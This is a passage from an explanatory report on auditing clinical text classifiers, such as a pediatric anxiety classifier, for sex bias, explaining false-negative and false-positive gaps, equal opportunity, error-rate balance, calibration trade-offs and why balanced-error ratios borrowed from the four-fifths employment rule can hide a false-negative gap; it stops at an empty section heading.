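# False-negative gaps and balanced-error ratios in auditing clinical text classifiers for sex bias

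## What errors does a clinical text classifier make, and how are they counted for each sex?

A clinical text classifier is a computer program that uses clinicians' notes about a patient to predict whether the patient has a particular condition, such as an anxiety disorder. It can miss a patient who has the condition, or raise a false alarm for one who does not. Auditors who look for sex bias ask whether the classifier makes either error more often for one sex. Their answer depends partly on whether they compare the rates of missed cases, the rates of false alarms, or the average of the two. A classifier that misses many more girls than boys can still have nearly equal average error rates for the two sexes.

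Hospitals have reason to want such programs because much of what clinicians know about a patient is recorded in free text, which is hard to search or tabulate. This is especially true in mental health care. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025), a study of anxiety in children, describes free text as the primary source of information in that field.

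### From notes to a flag

Most current classifiers of this kind start from a language model, a neural network already trained on a large body of text. The traditional choice is an encoder, which processes a whole passage at once, so its representation of each word depends on the words before and after it. Developers train an encoder by hiding some words and adjusting the network until it predicts them well. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on 53.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from medical papers and clinical notes, hiding 30% of the tokens in a first phase and 15% in a second.

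Once a network can fill in missing words, developers fine-tune it to predict a diagnosis. They gather the notes of past patients whose diagnoses are on record, add a final layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and adjust the network until that number tends to be high for patients with the condition and low for everyone else. For a new patient, the number serves as the predicted probability of the condition. Ive and colleagues built their anxiety classifier this way from Clinical-BigBird, an encoder that accepts up to 4,096 tokens at a time, while many older encoders accept at most 512.

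Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, can do the same job, and they do it better after fine-tuning. *MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several models predicted patients' discharge diagnoses from what was known on admission. An encoder with 150 million parameters beat a generative model with 27 billion that had no training for the task, but the larger generative models that the team fine-tuned beat the encoder. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) also found that fine-tuning beat prompting for sorting passages from clinical notes into stigmatizing, privileging and neutral. The best model's F1, a performance score from 0 to 1, reached 0.96 on delivery notes from a New York health system, but scores fell below 0.70 on notes from a Boston hospital. A classifier's error rates therefore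 depend on the patients and notes it is tested on, and an audit at one hospital may not hold at the next.

Whatever its design, the classifier flags every patient whose predicted probability is at or above a threshold. Ive and colleagues used 0.5, a common default. In *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support*, Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues (2023) used 0.05 for a program that screens hospital patients for opioid misuse. At that setting it produced about 26 alerts per 1,000 patients in validation, which the team judged acceptable for the hospital's addiction specialists. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that medical consequences should determine the threshold. In their example, a model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant.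 Surgeons who choose advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more accept up to nine such operations on benign tumors for each one on a malignant tumor.

In the opioid program, software converts the notes from a patient's first 24 hours in hospital into standard codes for medical concepts and feeds them to a neural network. If the result reaches the threshold, an alert recommending a consultation with an addiction specialist appears when a clinician opens the patient's chart. Clinicians can dismiss the alert, as UW School of Medicine and Public Health explains in *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*. An anxiety classifier would also advise rather than diagnose. *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety* (2026), from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that supplied the notes for the anxiety study, describes such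 systems as support for clinicians. A false alarm at least reaches a clinician who can overrule it, but a missed patient generates no alert, and her care continues as it would have without the program.

Auditors count errors by comparing each prediction with a label, the recorded answer for that patient. Labels usually come from the diagnosis codes that hospitals enter for billing and record-keeping. Ive and colleagues counted a child as having anxiety if the record contained any of 32 codes, including those for panic disorder, separation anxiety and adjustment disorder with anxiety, and they gave the classifier only notes from before the first such diagnosis. The labels for the opioid program came instead from screening questionnaires that more than 50,000 patients had answered. A code shows that a clinician diagnosed a condition, which doesn't guarantee that the patient has it, and *Detecting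 Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that codes and chief concerns alone detected cases with uneven accuracy. The definitions below assume that the labels are correct.

### The two-by-two table

Each patient is labeled as having the condition or not, and the classifier either flags the patient or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Has the condition | Does not have the condition |
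|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

All the basic rates are fractions of these four counts. They differ mainly in the group of patients that goes into the denominator.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of patients with the condition whom the classifier misses |
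| Sensitivity, or true-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of patients with the condition whom it flags; equal to 1 − FNR |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of patients without the condition whom it flags |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | Share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged; equal to 1 − FPR |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged patients who have the condition |
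| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all patients | Share of the group that has the condition |

FNR and FPR are calculated down the columns of the two-by-two table, so they describe what the classifier did given the patient's true condition. PPV is calculated along the top row and gives the chance that a flag is right, which is what a clinician facing an alert wants to know. Even when FNR and FPR stay the same, PPV can change sharply with how common the condition is. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) illustrates this with a blood test for prostate cancer that has a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.93. A positive result is right about 97% of the time among 80-year-old men if 80% of them have the cancer, but less than 5% of the time among 25-year-old men if 0.5% have it.

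The threshold affects both FNR and FPR. Raising it removes flags from some patients who have the condition, which increases FNR, and from some who don't, which decreases FPR. Lowering it does the reverse. A developer can therefore reduce missed cases by accepting more false alarms, without changing the model, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

### Counting errors separately for girls and boys

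A subgroup audit repeats this count for each group. The auditor runs the classifier on patients whose notes were not used in training, sorts them by the sex in their records, fills in a two-by-two table for each sex, and calculates the rates from each table. The gap is the female rate minus the male rate. A positive FNR gap means the classifier misses a larger share of the female patients who have the condition than of the male patients who have it.

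Some auditors subtract in the opposite order, so anyone comparing two audits needs to check the sign first. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, an audit of a program that detects pneumonia on X-rays, subtracts the female rate from the male rate and reports an FPR gap of −0.073. The gap is negative because female patients had the higher rate. Among 250 patients of each sex without pneumonia, the program wrongly flagged 73 women and 55 men.

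In an invented example, a classifier screens 1,000 girls, of whom 200 have anxiety, and 1,000 boys, of whom 120 do. Its FNR is 0.42 for girls and 0.30 for boys, and its FPR is 0.30 for both.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| With anxiety | 200 | 120 |
| – flagged (TP) | 116 | 84 |
| – missed (FN) | 84 | 36 |
| Without anxiety | 800 | 880 |
| – wrongly flagged (FP) | 240 | 264 |
| – correctly left unflagged (TN) | 560 | 616 |
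| FNR | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| PPV | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 0.676 | 0.700 |

The classifier misses 84 girls and 36 boys, a difference of 48. Half of that difference arises because more girls than boys have anxiety in this example. Even at the boys' FNR of 0.30, the classifier would miss 60 of the 200 girls with anxiety, which is 24 more than the number of boys it misses. The other 24 come from the higher FNR for girls. Because raw counts of missed patients combine these two effects, auditors compare rates first and then convert the gap back into a number of patients.

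The classifier wrongly flags 264 boys and 240 girls, but its false-positive rate (FPR) is 30% for both sexes. The counts differ because more boys than girls do not have anxiety. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged children who have anxiety, is higher for girls (116 of 356) than for boys (84 of 348). A flag is therefore more likely to be correct for a girl, even though the classifier is less likely to flag a girl with anxiety than a boy with anxiety.

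### Why accuracy can hide the gap

Accuracy is the share of all patients, with or without the condition, whom the classifier labels correctly. In the example it is 68.8% overall, 67.6% for girls and 70.0% for boys. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would see a 2.4-point difference between the sexes and might well consider it acceptable, although the FNR gap is 12 points. The accuracy gap is smaller because only one girl in five has anxiety and only those girls can be missed cases, so the 12-point FNR gap lowers girls' accuracy by 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 points. A difference in FNR has less effect on accuracy when the condition is rarer.

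The accuracy gap between the sexes can disappear. If the classifier wrongly flagged 216 girls instead of 240, its accuracy would be exactly 70% for both sexes, but it would still miss the same 84 girls. Because accuracy counts every error the same, 24 fewer false alarms offset 24 additional missed cases. Van Calster and colleagues observe that in medicine the two errors almost always have different consequences, and that missing a case is typically the more serious error. High accuracy also does not show that a classifier finds anyone. A program that flagged none of these 2,000 children would classify 84% of them correctly, compared with 68.8% in the example, but its FNR would be 1 for both sexes.

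In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) rebuilt published models for patients with heart failure. The models used laboratory and clinical measurements rather than notes, and their mean accuracy was about 84%, as in the earlier literature. The researchers calculated error rates by sex under 16 variations of the training data and inputs. FNR was significantly higher for women in 13 of the variations, by between 3 and 18 percentage points. Of the 60 papers on heart-failure prediction that they reviewed in full, only three drew attention to sex differences in performance.

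Percentage points and percentages are also easily confused when reporting gaps. If FNR is 0.42 for girls and 0.30 for boys, the gap is 12 percentage points, but the girls' rate is 40% higher, since 0.12 is 40% of 0.30. The relative difference also depends on which rate is reported. The same result expressed as sensitivity is 0.58 for girls and 0.70 for boys, which is still a gap of 12 points, but the girls' rate is only 17% lower. The abstract of the pediatric anxiety study reports a "9% higher" FNR for female patients, but the difference is 9 percentage points. Averaged over the study's five age groups, FNR was about 0.45 for girls and 0.36 for boys, so the girls' rate was roughly 25% higher.

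## What do equal opportunity, false-positive parity and error-rate balance each require?

To call a 12-point FNR gap unfair, an auditor needs a requirement that the classifier has failed to meet. Equal opportunity requires the same FNR for both sexes, false-positive parity requires the same FPR, and error-rate balance requires both. All three compare female and male patients whose true condition is the same, so a classifier can satisfy any of them and still flag more female than male patients if more female patients have the condition.

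In the usual notation, Y = 1 means that a patient has the condition, and Ŷ = 1 means that the classifier flags the patient. The vertical bar means "given that". The female false-negative rate (FNR) is P(Ŷ = 0 ∣ Y = 1, female), the probability that the classifier fails to flag a patient given that she is female and has the condition.

| Requirement | In words | As a conditional probability | Patients it protects |
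|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Among patients with the condition, the classifier misses the same share of each sex | P(Ŷ = 0 ∣ Y = 1, female) = P(Ŷ = 0 ∣ Y = 1, male) | Those who have the condition |
| False-positive parity | Among patients without the condition, the classifier flags the same share of each sex | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, female) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, male) | Those who do not have it |
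| Error-rate balance | Both of the above | Both equations hold | Both |

The classifier in the invented example satisfies false-positive parity, with an FPR of 0.30 for both sexes. It fails equal opportunity because of its 12-point FNR gap, so it also fails error-rate balance. An auditor who tested only for false-positive parity would pass it.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) as a weaker form of error-rate balance, which they called "equalized odds". Chouldechova used the term "error rate balance" in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). False-positive parity is better known as predictive equality, the name Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues gave it in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017).

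Later papers do not always use these names in the same way. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes equal opportunity as equal false-positive rates, whereas Hardt and colleagues defined it by true-positive rates. The two definitions agree if one treats as positive the outcome that the other treats as negative. For a lender, Y = 1 usually means that the borrower repays, but for a court it usually means that the defendant reoffends, so the people with a claim to good treatment are those with Y = 0. The same reversal occurs in medicine. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) audited programs that predict "no finding" on an X-ray. A sick patient labelled "no finding" is a false positive for that label, so the paper's under-diagnosis rate is an FPR, although it counts the same patients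 as the FNR in this report. The review *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* wrongly presents equal opportunity as stronger than equalized odds. Equal opportunity is one of the two conditions that make up equalized odds, so it is weaker.

### Is a diagnostic flag a benefit?

Hardt and colleagues had loans, college places and promotions in mind, and they call Y = 1 the "advantaged" outcome. For loans, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. It places no condition on how the lender treats people who would default. They tried it on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With one cutoff, among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants. Setting a separate cutoff for each group to satisfy equal opportunity removed this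 difference.

Medical papers sometimes borrow the definition together with its examples. *Challenges in Reducing Bias Using Post-Processing Fairness for Breast Cancer Stage Classification* explains Y = 1 as a positive outcome "like loan repayment, college admission, or promotion", although the program it studies classifies tumors. Having a disease is not an advantage, so the comparison works only if being flagged benefits the patient.

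For a patient who has the condition, being flagged is plausibly a benefit. A flag for a girl with anxiety resembles a loan offer to someone who would repay, because it gives her access to something she could use. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* uses this reasoning to adopt equal opportunity in an audit of a calculator for urinary tract infections in children, since a child with an infection should have the same chance of a high-risk result regardless of race. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that in triage, where a program helps to decide who sees a clinician first, a sick patient declared healthy gets the lowest priority. Chouldechova notes that even in criminal justice, some risk scores direct help to the people most likely to reoffend, and a high score can then be a benefit.

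The comparison with lending is much weaker for patients who do not have the condition. When a lender approves someone who later defaults, the lender bears much of the loss. Hardt and colleagues count this in favor of equal opportunity, because the company that loses money from poor predictions can also improve them. When a classifier wrongly flags a healthy girl, she bears part of the harm, such as an unnecessary assessment and perhaps a mistaken diagnosis. If a hospital lowered its threshold for girls so that it missed fewer cases, it would shift some of the harm from its poor predictions onto girls without the condition.

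A diagnostic flag therefore benefits some patients and burdens others, so a common rule of thumb is hard to apply. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, recommend equal opportunity where a positive prediction is desirable, as in hiring, and predictive equality where it is undesirable, as in firing. They also list disease prediction, firing and child maltreatment assessment as cases where precision matters more than finding every positive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests instead that equal FNRs may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look, and equal FPRs for a decision to detain someone.

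The disagreement is largely about what happens after the flag. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that fairness depends on how the resulting intervention affects people and is not an inherent property of a model. If a flag led straight to medication, healthy patients would have a strong claim to equal FPRs. An anxiety classifier like the one described above only prompts a clinician to look again, so its flags are closer to an offer than to a penalty, and equal opportunity suits it better than false-positive parity does. How much better depends on how harmful a missed case is relative to a false flag.

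### Why demand both rates?

Equal opportunity requires only that FNRs be equal across the sexes, so a classifier can satisfy it however many healthy patients it flags. Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary employer who hires one of two qualified women, one of two qualified men, and 94 unqualified men. The employer satisfies equal opportunity because half the qualified applicants of each sex are hired.

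For a clinical example, suppose a program misses 5% of boys with anxiety and wrongly flags 10% of boys without it. For girls, it flags 95% at random. It will miss about 5% of girls with anxiety, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But among children without anxiety, it wrongly flags about 760 of 800 girls and 88 of 880 boys. An audit of FNR alone would not reveal that the program flags girls at random.

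Less extreme versions could easily arise when a developer tries to close a gap. In the invented example, the classifier leaves 644 girls unflagged, of whom 84 have anxiety. Flagging two in seven of these girls at random would catch about 24 of the 84 and lower the girls' FNR to 0.30, the same as the boys'. It would also wrongly flag another 160 girls, raising their FPR from 0.30 to 0.50. Lowering the girls' threshold instead would add fewer false alarms if the scores carry any information, but it would still add some.

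False-positive parity has the opposite weakness, because the FPR does not count missed cases. A program that flagged 30% of girls at random would match the boys' FPR of 0.30 while missing 70% of the girls with anxiety. The best argument for error-rate balance is that a program that predicts poorly for girls cannot satisfy it by flagging more or fewer of them, since one of the two error rates would then differ from the boys'.

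Error-rate balance does not guarantee good predictions. A program that flags nobody satisfies it, with an FNR of 1 and an FPR of 0 for both sexes. It can also be hard to achieve without making predictions worse for someone. Each threshold gives a pair of error rates, and each sex has its own set of pairs. Equal opportunity requires only a threshold for girls and a threshold for boys at which the FNRs match. Error-rate balance also requires the FPRs to match at those two thresholds, and there may be no useful pair of thresholds that achieves both. In that case, Hardt and colleagues have the program flag everyone above a higher threshold, no one below a lower one, and a random share of the people in between.

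In the credit data, a lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity but only 80.2% under equalized odds. The scores were more accurate for white applicants, but equalized odds kept the lender from using that extra accuracy because it had to classify every group as poorly as the group that was hardest to classify. For a clinic, that would mean more errors among boys with no benefit to girls. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that worsening a model for one group to achieve equality is ethically desirable. An auditor who accepts this objection can still compare both rates, because a large FPR gap shows how a program came to satisfy equal opportunity, even if nobody plans to eliminate the gap.

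### Equal error rates and the meaning of a flag

FPR is the share of patients without the condition who are flagged, and its complement is specificity. It is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, FP / (TP + FP), because both involve false positives. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged patients who do not have the condition, and it is the complement of precision (PPV). In the invented example, FPR is 0.30 for both sexes, but the false discovery rate is 0.67 for girls and 0.76 for boys. An auditor who calculated 1 − PPV and called it FPR would report a gap of 9 points when the FPRs are equal.

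The two measures can favor different sexes. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated both for the "no finding" label. In most of their datasets, sick female patients were more likely than sick male patients to get a clean result. Yet the false discovery rate, here the chance that a patient with a clean result is sick, tended to be lower for female patients. The team attributes the difference to prevalence.

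Chouldechova gives the exact relation between these quantities. Take a group of N patients in which the condition has prevalence p. The number with the condition is pN, and the classifier flags a share 1 − FNR of them. The number without it is (1 − p)N, and the classifier flags a share FPR of those:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

FP = (1 − p)N × FPR

Since PPV is TP / (TP + FP), the ratio of false to true positives, FP / TP, equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the second line by the first gives

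(1 − PPV) / PPV = [(1 − p) / p] × FPR / (1 − FNR)

and solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

The identity follows from arithmetic on the two-by-two table, so it holds for any classifier that finds at least one case. If two groups have the same FNR and FPR but different prevalence, their PPVs must differ. The only exception is when the FPR is 0, which makes both PPVs 1 whatever the prevalence.

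Suppose a developer improves the invented classifier until both error rates are 0.30 for both sexes. Prevalence is still 20% among girls and 12% among boys.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| With anxiety | 200 | 120 |
| – flagged (TP) | 140 | 84 |
| Without anxiety | 800 | 880 |
| – wrongly flagged (FP) | 240 | 264 |
| FNR | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| PPV | 140 / 380 = 0.37 | 84 / 348 = 0.24 |

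Error-rate balance now holds, but a flag is correct 37% of the time for girls and 24% of the time for boys. An auditor who requires equal PPV (predictive parity) would call the classifier biased. The developer could satisfy that auditor by reducing the boys' FPR to 0.16 without changing the other error rates, but then healthy girls would be almost twice as likely as healthy boys to be flagged. Lowering the girls' PPV to the boys' level without changing either FPR would require the classifier to miss 62% of girls with anxiety.

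Chouldechova derived the identity to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both statements were accurate. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a program with equal PPVs could not also have equal error rates. Equalizing the FPRs while keeping the PPVs equal would have raised the FNR for Black defendants to about 0.7. Chouldechova concludes that it may be better in some cases to let the PPVs differ.

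The same choice seems reasonable for a classifier that screens for anxiety. Unequal PPVs have a drawback, since clinicians who notice that flags for boys are more often wrong may start to ignore them. But in the table above, the PPVs differ only because anxiety is more common among the girls. Among children with anxiety, girls and boys are equally likely to be flagged, and the same is true among children without it.

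### Calibration

Many classifiers show clinicians a predicted probability as well as a flag. Clinicians need those probabilities to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of girls with a score of 0.3 have the condition, and likewise for boys. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration conflicts with a version of error-rate balance for scores. This version requires the two groups to have the same average score among patients with the condition, and also among patients without it. Calibrated scores can meet both requirements only if prevalence is the same in the two groups or prediction is perfect.

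The invented example shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score for each sex must equal the prevalence of anxiety, 0.20 for girls and 0.12 for boys. If children with anxiety have the same average score y in both sexes, and children without it have the same average score x, then 0.20y + 0.80x = 0.20 for girls and 0.12y + 0.88x = 0.12 for boys. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

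This theorem applies only to error-rate balance combined with calibration, so error-rate balance alone remains possible. Both requirements can sometimes be met if calibration applies to the scores and error-rate balance to the flags. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that calibrated scores can produce flags with equal FNRs and FPRs at a single threshold, provided that the data are informative enough, and they constructed such scores for COMPAS. The PPVs of the flags still differ, as Chouldechova's identity implies.

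Equal opportunity alone is easier to meet, but if the scores themselves must meet it, developers may have to withhold information about some people. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) defined a score's FNR as its average shortfall from 1 among people with the condition. They found that calibrated scores can have equal FNRs under this definition. When developers cannot improve the worse-off group's scores, however, the best available method is to withhold information about the better-off group. In the invented example, a developer would pick some boys at random and replace their scores with 0.12, the average for all boys. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this, especially in health care.

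Approximate equality may be enough in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying requirements that are incompatible in theory. How close a model can come depends on the difference in prevalence. If prevalence is 20% in one group and 12% in the other, and error rates are 0.30 in both, the PPVs differ by 13 points, and few auditors would call them approximately equal.

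A more basic objection is that equal error rates are the wrong goal. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, and that fairness depends on thresholds that give each kind of error its proper weight. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also point out that a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard. On this view, a girl and a boy with the same predicted probability should get the same decision, even if the classifier then misses more girls. The argument is persuasive when the scores are equally informative for both sexes, but much less so when the classifier has learned less about girls, because a girl with anxiety may then get a low score for reasons unrelated to her health.

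Error rates alone cannot show why a classifier violates equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders, one whose scores depend directly on an applicant's group and another whose scores depend on income, which differs between groups and affects repayment. The two can produce exactly the same pattern of scores, groups and outcomes, so no test based only on those three things can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore regard a violation of equal opportunity as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a classifier is unfair.

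## What does a balanced-error ratio measure, and when does it hide a false-negative gap?

An auditor who checks both FNR and FPR ends up with two gaps, which may point in opposite directions. The balanced error rate (BER) reduces the two rates to one number for each sex, their plain average:

**BER = (FNR + FPR) / 2**

The BER ratio then compares the sexes. The group thought to be at a disadvantage, here girls, goes on top:

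**BER ratio = female BER / male BER**

A ratio above 1 means the classifier has a higher average error rate for girls than for boys. In the invented example, FNR is 0.42 for girls and 0.30 for boys, and FPR is 0.30 for both. BER is therefore 0.36 for girls and 0.30 for boys, and the ratio is 1.20. Ive and colleagues treat a ratio above 1.25 as a sign of significant bias against the group in the numerator, so this classifier passes by their standard, even though it fails equal opportunity because its FNR is 12 percentage points higher for girls.

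BER and error-rate balance are different, despite their similar names. Any classifier that meets error-rate balance has a BER ratio of 1, unless it makes no errors, in which case the ratio is undefined. But a BER ratio of 1 does not guarantee error-rate balance, because two groups can have the same average of false-positive and false-negative rates even when the individual rates differ.

### The case for a single number

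Prevalence enters into accuracy but not into BER. If p is the prevalence of the condition in a group, then

accuracy = 1 − [p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR]

whereas BER gives each error rate half the weight whatever the prevalence. If only 2% of the girls in the invented example had anxiety, instead of 20%, the accuracy gap between the sexes would shrink from 2.4 points to 0.24, but the BER gap would stay at 6 points. An auditor can therefore compare groups in which the condition is more and less common, as long as FNR and FPR themselves do not change with prevalence.

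BER is also hard to improve by flagging more or fewer patients at random. A program that flags a random share q of patients misses 1 − q of those with the condition and wrongly flags q of those without it. These two rates add up to 1, so BER is 0.5 whatever q is, even if the program flags nobody. The program that satisfied equal opportunity by flagging 95% of girls at random has a BER of 0.5 for girls and 0.075 for boys, and an auditor would notice the resulting ratio of 6.7.

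A single number is also convenient. An audit that compares the two sexes and two racial groups within each of five age groups produces 20 gaps in FNR and FPR, but only ten BER ratios. A hospital can set a limit on a ratio in advance and track the ratio across versions of a classifier.

But BER loses this advantage over accuracy when exactly half of each group has the condition, because setting p to 0.5 in the formula above gives accuracy = 1 − BER. Ive and colleagues tested their anxiety classifier on such samples, because they matched each child with anxiety to a child of the same sex without it. BER therefore gives the same information as accuracy in their comparison of girls and boys.

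### An error rate that is good when high

Ive and colleagues credit their use of BER to Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), whose paper *Certifying and removing disparate impact* had a different purpose. They wanted to test whether an employer's algorithm could disadvantage women or a racial minority, without having access to the algorithm. They reasoned that if nobody can work out an applicant's sex from the rest of the data, no decision based on those data can strongly favor one sex. The auditor trains a program to guess each applicant's sex and calculates the BER of the guesses, which is the average of the share of men mistaken for women and the share of women mistaken for men. Guessing by coin toss gives a BER of 0.5. A high BER is good in this test because it means that the data reveal little about sex.

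Feldman and colleagues needed a measure they could connect to the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law. Under this rule, a hiring practice is suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The accuracy of the guesses cannot be compared directly with such a ratio, because accuracy depends on how many men and women applied. BER doesn't depend on those numbers, and standard machine-learning methods can minimize it.

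The connection takes only a few lines. Suppose an employer hires a share m of the men who apply and a share w of the women. An auditor who knows only the hiring decisions guesses "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected. These guesses are wrong for the rejected men, a share 1 − m, and for the hired women, a share w:

BER = (1 − m + w) / 2 = 1/2 − (m − w) / 2

At the limit of the four-fifths rule, w = 0.8m, or equivalently m = 1.25w. Substituting this gives

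**BER = 1/2 − w/8**

If an employer hires 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio of the rates is exactly 0.8 and BER is 0.45. If the employer hires only 20% of women, BER falls to 0.35, well below the limit of 0.475 for that rate. A policy that breaks the rule always makes sex predictable with a BER no higher than the limit. Conversely, if a program can predict sex from the data with a BER below the limit, an employer could break the rule by hiring everyone the program classifies as a man. An auditor who cannot get BER down to the limit, even with a good program, has evidence that the data cannot support a decision that breaks the rule. Feldman and colleagues tried three types of classifier on data that had passed their test, and none produced a disparity that broke the rule.

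A clinical audit that scores diagnoses within each sex uses the same formula differently. The hiring test computes one BER for all applicants, and each sex supplies one of its two error rates. The clinical audit computes a separate BER for each sex, using the error rates for patients with and without the condition. A BER of 0.05 would be excellent for a diagnostic classifier, but it would worry an auditor of hiring data because it would mean that almost everyone's sex could be predicted from the data. The theorem of Feldman and colleagues relates a single BER to a ratio of hiring rates, so it cannot justify any particular cutoff for a ratio of two BERs.

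Even in its original use, BER can make a large disparity look small because it depends on the difference between the hiring rates rather than their ratio. An employer who hires 2% of men and 1% of women falls far short of the four-fifths rule, but BER is 0.495, close to the 0.5 that a coin toss would give. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their limit becomes useless as w approaches zero, and that a company could exploit this by interviewing many women it does not intend to hire, which would lower w.

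### Where the cutoffs come from

The four-fifths rule began as a California guideline in 1972, and federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It was a screen for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another. The US Supreme Court had established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company's high school diploma and intelligence test requirements excluded many Black applicants.

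A hiring process fails the rule if the disadvantaged group's hiring rate divided by the majority's is below 0.80. Feldman and colleagues also divided the majority's rate by the disadvantaged group's, which makes the limit 1/0.80 = 1.25. Ive and colleagues apply this limit to BERs, but with the disadvantaged group's rate on top. This makes sense because, unlike a high hiring rate, a high error rate is bad.

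The preprint by Ive and colleagues uses a cutoff of 0.85 for bias in the other direction. Swapping the two groups turns any ratio into its reciprocal, so the equivalent of 1.25 is 0.80. With limits of 0.85 and 1.25, whether a classifier passes can depend on which sex has the higher BER. If BER is 0.48 for girls and 0.40 for boys, the ratio is 1.20 and the classifier passes. If the figures are reversed, the ratio is 0.83 and it fails. In an audit meant to protect girls, these limits would therefore allow a larger disparity against girls than against boys.

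A more basic objection is that the four-fifths rule should not be used outside employment law. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that computer scientists turned one part of a legal process into a general measure of fairness, which popular fairness software then spread. They point out that breaking the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Regulators with few resources used the rule as a shortcut, whereas judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. A court must also decide which population to compare against, and the employer can defend the practice as a business necessity. A ratio of 1.25 therefore cannot determine whether there is disparate impact even in a hiring case, and a BER ratio does not measure hiring.

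Watkins and colleagues also observe that the ratio changes depending on which outcome is counted. If an employer hires 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is about 0.95, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The same employer rejects 5% of men and 10% of women, so the ratio of women's rejection rate to men's is 2. The four-fifths rule avoids this ambiguity by always counting the desirable outcome, which is being selected.

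This is a serious problem for the BER ratio, which counts the undesirable outcome. Suppose BER is 0.13 for girls and 0.10 for boys. The ratio is 1.30, above the limit of 1.25, so the classifier fails. If the auditor instead compares average rates of correct results, 0.87 and 0.90, the ratio is 0.97, and the classifier easily passes the 0.80 minimum. The second comparison is closer to the original rule, but it is very lenient. With a BER of 0.10 for boys, the classifier would pass until the BER for girls exceeded 0.28. An auditor can still defend 1.25 as a convention, and setting a limit in advance prevents a developer from picking one after seeing the results. But nothing in employment law shows that a diagnostic program becomes unfair when its average error rate is 25% higher for one sex.

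The four-fifths rule has also lost much of its official support. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to scale back enforcement of disparate-impact liability. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to drop the rule. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) describes a Justice Department opinion against the commission's guidelines, but says that private and state-law claims survive. In health care, a separate 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required hospitals and other providers to start making reasonable efforts by May 2025 to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from patient care decision support tools, but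 it set no numerical cutoff.

### What moves the ratio

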